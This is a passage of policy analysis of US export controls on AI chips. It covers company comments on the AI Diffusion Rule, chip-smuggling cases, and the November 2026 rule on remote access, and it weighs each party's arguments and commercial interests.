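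Patel and colleagues went further and called the rule "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". They had good reason to think these companies would gain an advantage over rivals from Tier 2 countries. But capture normally means that companies shaped a rule for their own benefit, and what is known of their lobbying suggests the opposite. Amazon and Microsoft belonged to the Information Technology Industry Council, which had asked the commerce secretary not to rush the rule out. Glueck wrote that officials had defended the rule as protection for American cloud companies against foreign competition, and he rejected that help: "we don't need a ride, we need government to get out of the way".

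Patel and colleagues expected most of the largest specialist AI cloud companies, such as CoreWeave in the United States and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, to keep growing in Tier 1 and get licences for Tier 2. But they thought the rule endangered the business of many companies that build data centres and lease out the space, and had planned large projects in Tier 2 countries such as Malaysia.

### Microsoft's proposal

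Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, set out the company's position in a 27 February 2025 blog post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI global race*. He wanted to keep what he called the rule's "qualitative" provisions, meaning the security standards for data centres and the restrictions on what operators could let customers do. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have enough resources to approve companies faster and catch more smuggling.

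Smith wanted the new administration to remove the "quantitative caps", simplify the 41-page text and stop placing friendly countries in Tier 2. He named nine: Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. He argued that customers there would commit to American cloud services only if they were sure of getting more computing power later, and would otherwise turn to China.

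Microsoft had data centre operations in all nine, which gave it a large commercial interest there. A week before the post, Smith had joined the Polish prime minister in Warsaw to announce a $700 million expansion. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States. In May, Smith made the same case for keeping the standards and removing the caps in his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race* (Smith, 2025). He also described a partnership with G42 and another, with the investment funds BlackRock and MGX, that aimed to raise up to $100 billion for AI infrastructure and its supply chains.

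Smith did not say whether the caps he wanted to remove included the 50, 25 and 7 percent limits. They probably did, because he complained about limits on American companies' ability to build data centres, and Microsoft, as a trusted operator, would have faced only the percentage limits. Yet Patel and colleagues estimated that Microsoft could have met these limits nearly everywhere, and Smith wrote that a "solid majority" of its computing power would stay in the United States.

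Microsoft could have complied with the limit and still lost customers over it, though. Its capacity in all Tier 2 countries would have counted toward the same 25 percent, so how much it could offer in Poland would have depended on how much it had already built in India or the Gulf. A Polish bank choosing a supplier for a ten-year contract could not have predicted that, and BIS had set no country caps beyond 2027. Smith's argument was therefore more plausible for large, long contracts than for customers who needed a few hundred chips.

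He gave no example of a customer who had left, and the Polish expansion is some evidence against his claim. Microsoft announced it about a month after BIS published the rule, while Poland was in Tier 2. Patel and colleagues estimated that a cluster large enough to fill a country's whole cap would cost around $1 billion. The Polish project's $700 million also had to cover buildings and generators, so its chips would probably have fitted under the cap even without trusted operator status. However, Microsoft may have expected the new administration to change the rule.

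Smith's version would still have served some of BIS's aims, since security standards and audits address smuggling and theft directly. Without the caps, nothing would have limited how much computing power companies built in Tier 2, but the restrictions on use would have partly made up for that. An operator could not train the most advanced closed models outside Tier 1 without permission, or rent out computing power for such training to companies headquartered outside it. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, was allowed up to a quarter of the original training operations, and customers anywhere could run models. If Smith meant to keep all of these rules, companies could have built large clusters in the Gulf but could not legally have trained the next leading model there without permission.

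BIS can enforce a limit on chips by counting them, but enforcing a limit on training requires someone to know what the chips are doing. Patel and colleagues thought cloud companies would have to monitor customers' clusters of more than about 10,000 chips, which would reduce those customers' confidentiality. They also thought a cloud company should have a good idea of who was behind a training run that large. Smith's proposal would have relied heavily on Microsoft and its competitors to watch their own customers, which may be why he paired it with more money for Commerce.

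Smith was still worried in July 2026, more than a year after Commerce stopped enforcing the rule and its caps. Fortune (2026) quoted him saying that foreigners would not buy from American companies without "certainty of supply, continuity of supply".

### The control on model weights

Glueck wrote almost entirely about chips and data centres, but his remarks about DeepSeek also bear on the rule's control on model weights. He warned that customers who could not get American technology would build on models like DeepSeek's. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model for anyone to download, and the rule did not restrict published weights. A company in a Tier 2 country that could not get a copy of a leading American model could therefore have run a Chinese one instead.

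BIS had addressed this objection in the rule, which did not control closed models less capable than the best published one. Patel and colleagues wrote that the threshold of 10^26 training operations was twice the amount used to train Llama 405B, a large model that Meta had published. Once a developer published a model above that threshold, they explained, the threshold for closed models would rise to match it. The exemption for open models did not make the control pointless, but it let any developer, including a Chinese one, narrow the control by publishing a better model.

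Counting the training operations would have been difficult because developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. If text from closed models accounted for more than 10 percent of the training operations, the developer had to include the computing used to generate it in the count. Patel and colleagues pointed out that there was no established way to measure this, particularly when developers generate far more text than they keep. They still expected the three leading developers to get licences without much trouble, since those companies already had strong security.

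BIS never enforced the control on model weights and removed it in November 2026. The AI Diffusion Rule had let foreign customers use even the most advanced models over the internet, but by November the government had gone further in at least one case. Fortune reported in July that the government had blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

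## Anthropic's case for tighter limits and stronger enforcement

Anthropic wanted the government to bring the AI Diffusion Rule into force on schedule and then make parts of it stricter. It filed its comment on 29 April 2025, sixteen days before companies had to comply. Unlike Nvidia and Oracle, which sell computing power, Anthropic buys it to train and run its Claude models.

### The case against a pause

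Anthropic accepted that the new administration might change the rule, but asked it to leave the rule and its deadlines in place in the meantime. Its most immediate reason was that Chinese companies, it wrote, were already stockpiling heavily ahead of 15 May, and any delay would lead to more stockpiling.

Its figures came from earlier controls. Before Washington banned sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million of the chips for $16 billion, after receiving about a million in 2024. China's imports of chip-making machines rose 46 percent in 2023, as new restrictions approached. Buyers do rush when they expect a control, but those purchases were legal. Even before the AI Diffusion Rule, a Chinese company could not legally buy H100s through a Malaysian subsidiary, so Chinese stockpiling of such chips in spring 2025 would have meant smuggling. A pause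 would have given smugglers more time to buy chips in third countries without a licence check.

The second reason was timing. Anthropic expected "powerful AI" as early as late 2026 or 2027, meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. It thought the first country to build such systems would gain a decisive advantage. It cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that since late 2021 American developers had increased their training computation about fivefold each year, and Chinese developers about threefold. At those rates the American lead would grow 2.8-fold in two years. Anthropic also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who called the chip embargo his company's main constraint and said Chinese developers might need up to four times the computing power for the same results.

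All of this supports keeping chips away from Chinese developers, which the older controls were already meant to do. It supports limits on chip sales to India or Poland only to the extent that those chips end up in China or serve Chinese customers.

Anthropic's third reason concerned those countries directly. It warned that without limits, the United States could depend on foreign data centres within three to five years, because chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for companies to build everything at home and abroad at once, and some foreign governments were offering large subsidies. To prevent this, the rule required American operators to keep half their computing power at home. Anthropic compared the danger to what had happened with solar panels and batteries, which American companies developed but Chinese companies came to dominate. The comparison is loose, because American cloud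 companies would have owned many of the foreign data centres.

Anthropic had a commercial stake in the chip controls. It wrote that a shortage of chips was limiting American AI developers, and caps on foreign buyers would have left more chips for the data centres it rents from. Tighter controls would also have held back DeepSeek, a competitor. Nvidia had the opposite interest, because it sells chips and benefits from having more buyers. But the rule would also have restricted Anthropic, since it covered the weights of closed models like Claude, and Anthropic still asked for restrictions on "certain model weights".

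### The three requests

Anthropic's first request would have loosened the rule for some countries. The company suggested allowing Tier 2 countries with good data centre security and export controls to move up a tier and get more chips, for example by signing agreements with the United States to prevent smuggling. BIS could already double a country's cap in return for assurances, but moving up a tier would have let the country exceed the doubled cap.

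In the same request, Anthropic proposed a tighter limit that would have affected American cloud companies. Before a country at high risk of smuggling could host data centres with more than 50,000 chips from US companies, its government would have had to align its export controls with those of the United States, act against smuggling and remote access by China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. As written, the rule would have let the largest trusted operators exceed that number without an agreement between governments.

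Anthropic's second request was to lower the small-order exemption's limit of about 1,700 H100s a year. It did not propose a new limit, but wanted the End-User Review Committee, which includes the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, to weigh the smuggling risk against the burden on trade. Its third request was for more money, analysts and monitoring for BIS, though it did not specify an amount.

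### The dispute over the small-order exemption

Anthropic put the value of 1,700 H100s at about $40 million. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic's summary for the public, described the loophole as people making "multiple purchases just under this limit". Because the limit covered a buyer's purchases for the whole year, smugglers would have needed several buyers with no visible connection. Ten unrelated shell companies, each buying 1,700 H100s, could have obtained 17,000 in a year, worth about $400 million. That is a third of a country's cap, and none of it would have counted toward the cap. The limit reset every January, so the ten companies could also have bought 17,000 in December and another 17,000 a few weeks later.

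BIS had foreseen part of this. Subsidiaries shared their ultimate parent's allowance, and the exemption did not cover sales through distributors or transfers between companies in the same country. A buyer that reached the limit had to notify BIS, in addition to the exporter's paperwork, so ten shell companies would have left records. But BIS would have had to notice a connection that the owners were hiding, and the exporter could send the buyer's signed statement after the chips had shipped.

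Lowering the limit would have made the scheme harder without ending it. With a limit of 850 H100s each, the smugglers would have needed twenty companies to buy the same 17,000 chips. Setting up companies is cheap compared with $400 million of hardware, so checking who owns the buyer matters more than the exact threshold.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) thought BIS had made the exemption too narrow. It objected to the ban on distributors because manufacturers usually know the customer even when a distributor handles the sale, since they need details of a data centre's networking, power supply and intended use to supply it. In those cases the ban would only have produced extra licence applications. BIS could have met this objection by allowing distributors where the manufacturer named the final customer, though a manufacturer can know these technical details without knowing who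 controls the customer.

SIA also complained about the definition of "ultimate consignee." Export rules normally use the term for the party abroad that receives the goods, but for this exemption the regulation used it for the ultimate parent. BIS added to the confusion by defining it in the rule's introduction as the entity that owns the chips. An exporter relying on the usual meaning might have given each subsidiary its own allowance. Clearer wording would have helped honest exporters and closed a gap that worried Anthropic.

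SIA's last objection was that the threshold was already out of date, because the total processing performance (TPP) of some members' products had risen nearly fourfold in two years. The exemption covers about 1,700 H100s, but only about 425 chips with four times the TPP. As with the country cap, the total computing power stays the same, so SIA's argument depends on ordinary customers needing more of it each year, which was probably true. A fixed allowance would also have become less useful for training a leading model as the largest training clusters grew. That is a reason to raise the limit over time, unless smugglers can pool what many buyers receive.

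### The smuggling evidence and Nvidia's reply

Anthropic's best-known smuggling examples were its weakest. It wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in a prosthetic baby bump and packed GPUs with live lobsters. The article it cited for the first case describes a woman who tried to smuggle more than 200 Intel Alder Lake processors, which are ordinary PC processors, through customs in 2022. The lobster case, from 2023, did involve Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia also makes GPUs for games and office computers.

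A third example also fails as evidence about AI chips. Anthropic described a "major smuggling operation" that sent 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million to China through a South Korean company between August 2020 and August 2023. That is about $226 a chip, roughly a hundredth of the price Anthropic gives for an H100. Most of that period was also before the first US controls on AI chips.

On 1 May 2025, an Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC that American companies should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about large, heavy and sensitive electronics being smuggled in baby bumps or alongside lobsters. The spokesperson added that America could not "manipulate regulators" to win in AI. Complete AI servers are too heavy to hide under clothing, as Nvidia suggested, but smugglers can ship them as ordinary freight with false papers.

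Anthropic had better evidence for that kind of smuggling. Singapore prosecutors had brought a fraud case involving $390 million of servers, which Anthropic linked to DeepSeek. At the H100 price Anthropic used, that sum would buy about 16,600 chips, almost exactly the total for the ten shell companies, although servers contain other expensive parts. Anthropic also cited a report in The Information that several smuggling groups regularly handled deals above $100 million. These examples show that the sums in the loophole Anthropic described were realistic, but they don't show what share of China's computing power came from smuggling, and the Singapore case was still only an accusation.

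### Whether BIS could enforce the rule

Anthropic, Microsoft and SIA all doubted that BIS had enough resources. Anthropic and Microsoft wanted the government to provide more, which Microsoft sought partly to speed up approvals. SIA noted that the government was cutting staff just as BIS was due to take on a worldwide licensing system, and asked for a rule simple enough for BIS to enforce.

SIA had the more practical argument for 2025, since nobody could train hundreds of new investigators by 15 May. Anthropic's requests also conflicted in the short run. A lower small-order limit would have meant more licence applications, and without new staff BIS would have had less time to investigate suspicious orders. But simple rules alone do not prevent smuggling, since companies evaded the older ban on selling to Chinese subsidiaries, which was simple.

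### Diversion cases in 2025 and 2026

US prosecutors soon supplied stronger evidence of smuggling than Anthropic had. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people with using a Florida company as a front to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors said 400 A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020, had reached China. In December the department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and the later H200s, some of which authorities seized. Four buyers using their full allowance under the small-order exemption could have bought chips worth about that much.

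The AI Diffusion Rule might not have stopped the Florida scheme. The 400 A100s came to about 2 million TPP, well within one buyer's allowance and below the size at which an exporter had to report a shipment. Only a very low threshold would have caught it. Larger schemes would have been easier for BIS to spot.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, reports a far higher estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is roughly a million chips, or twenty times a Tier 2 country's cap. The estimate is much less certain than a guilty plea, but if it is even partly right, prosecutors have found only a small part of the trade.

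Chinese companies also used chips that never entered China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) described a gap in the rules that let them rent advanced chips in other countries. Investigators suspected Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, of selling them this access. SIA had warned BIS in April 2025 that companies could use AI chips without physical access to them and that chip makers could not control this use.

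In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the review of some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case decisions, although Anthropic had argued for tighter limits.

### The November 2026 rule

In November 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after revelations about his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. According to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026), his departure heightened concern that China could rent Nvidia's chips in Southeast Asia. BIS released its new rule within days and said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it (BIS, 2026).

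The main provision controls remote access. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS will decide applications case by case. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

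Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s. That is less than half of what a single buyer could have received each year under the small-order exemption. The limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work and data as a single system. A company could stay below it by renting from unconnected sites, much as smugglers could have divided orders among shell companies. But training a large model requires thousands of chips working closely together, so splitting them up would help far more with running models than with training them.

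The second provision requires a licence for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. The exemption for US-headquartered buyers applies only if the exporter reports the sale. BIS also brought back the older licence requirements for parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. It set no country caps and dropped the worldwide licence requirement.

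The November 2026 rule is closer in structure to what the AI Diffusion Rule's critics wanted. It drops the caps, the tiers and the limits on where American cloud companies could build, and it keeps the manufacturing exception, as TechNet had asked. American cloud companies of any size can use the exclusion for US buyers, which addresses SIA's complaint that trusted operator status favoured a few very large companies. Microsoft saw the caps removed but lost the security standards it had wanted BIS to keep, and Singapore and Indonesia, two of the countries it had called friends, now face licensing.

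The new rule acts on remote access by China and is tougher on countries with a high risk of smuggling. Anthropic had asked for both measures and may have influenced them. But Anthropic had proposed giving cooperative governments more chips in return for security agreements, while BIS threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements. Under the new rule, smugglers can also move their orders to countries without a licence requirement, which a worldwide rule was designed to prevent.

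### How companies responded

Nvidia had begun to restrict its customers before the rule appeared. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia had told cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, and quoted the complaint that this would "definitely hurt business". After BIS released the rule, Nvidia warned buyers about the legal risks of giving Chinese companies access, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* (2026).

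Suppliers then went further than the rule required. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, relayed a report that Nvidia had halted deliveries to the region and that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had been told to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. BIS had required licences for sales there but had not banned them. AIAIAI.FYI cites a SemiAnalysis count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The delays may end once BIS starts issuing licences, so the lasting loss could be much smaller.

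Companies and trade associations can send BIS comments until 19 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster advised them to focus on the 12 million TPP threshold and how BIS decides which data centres are linked. It also called some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable", which matters to data centre operators who believed those rentals were legal.
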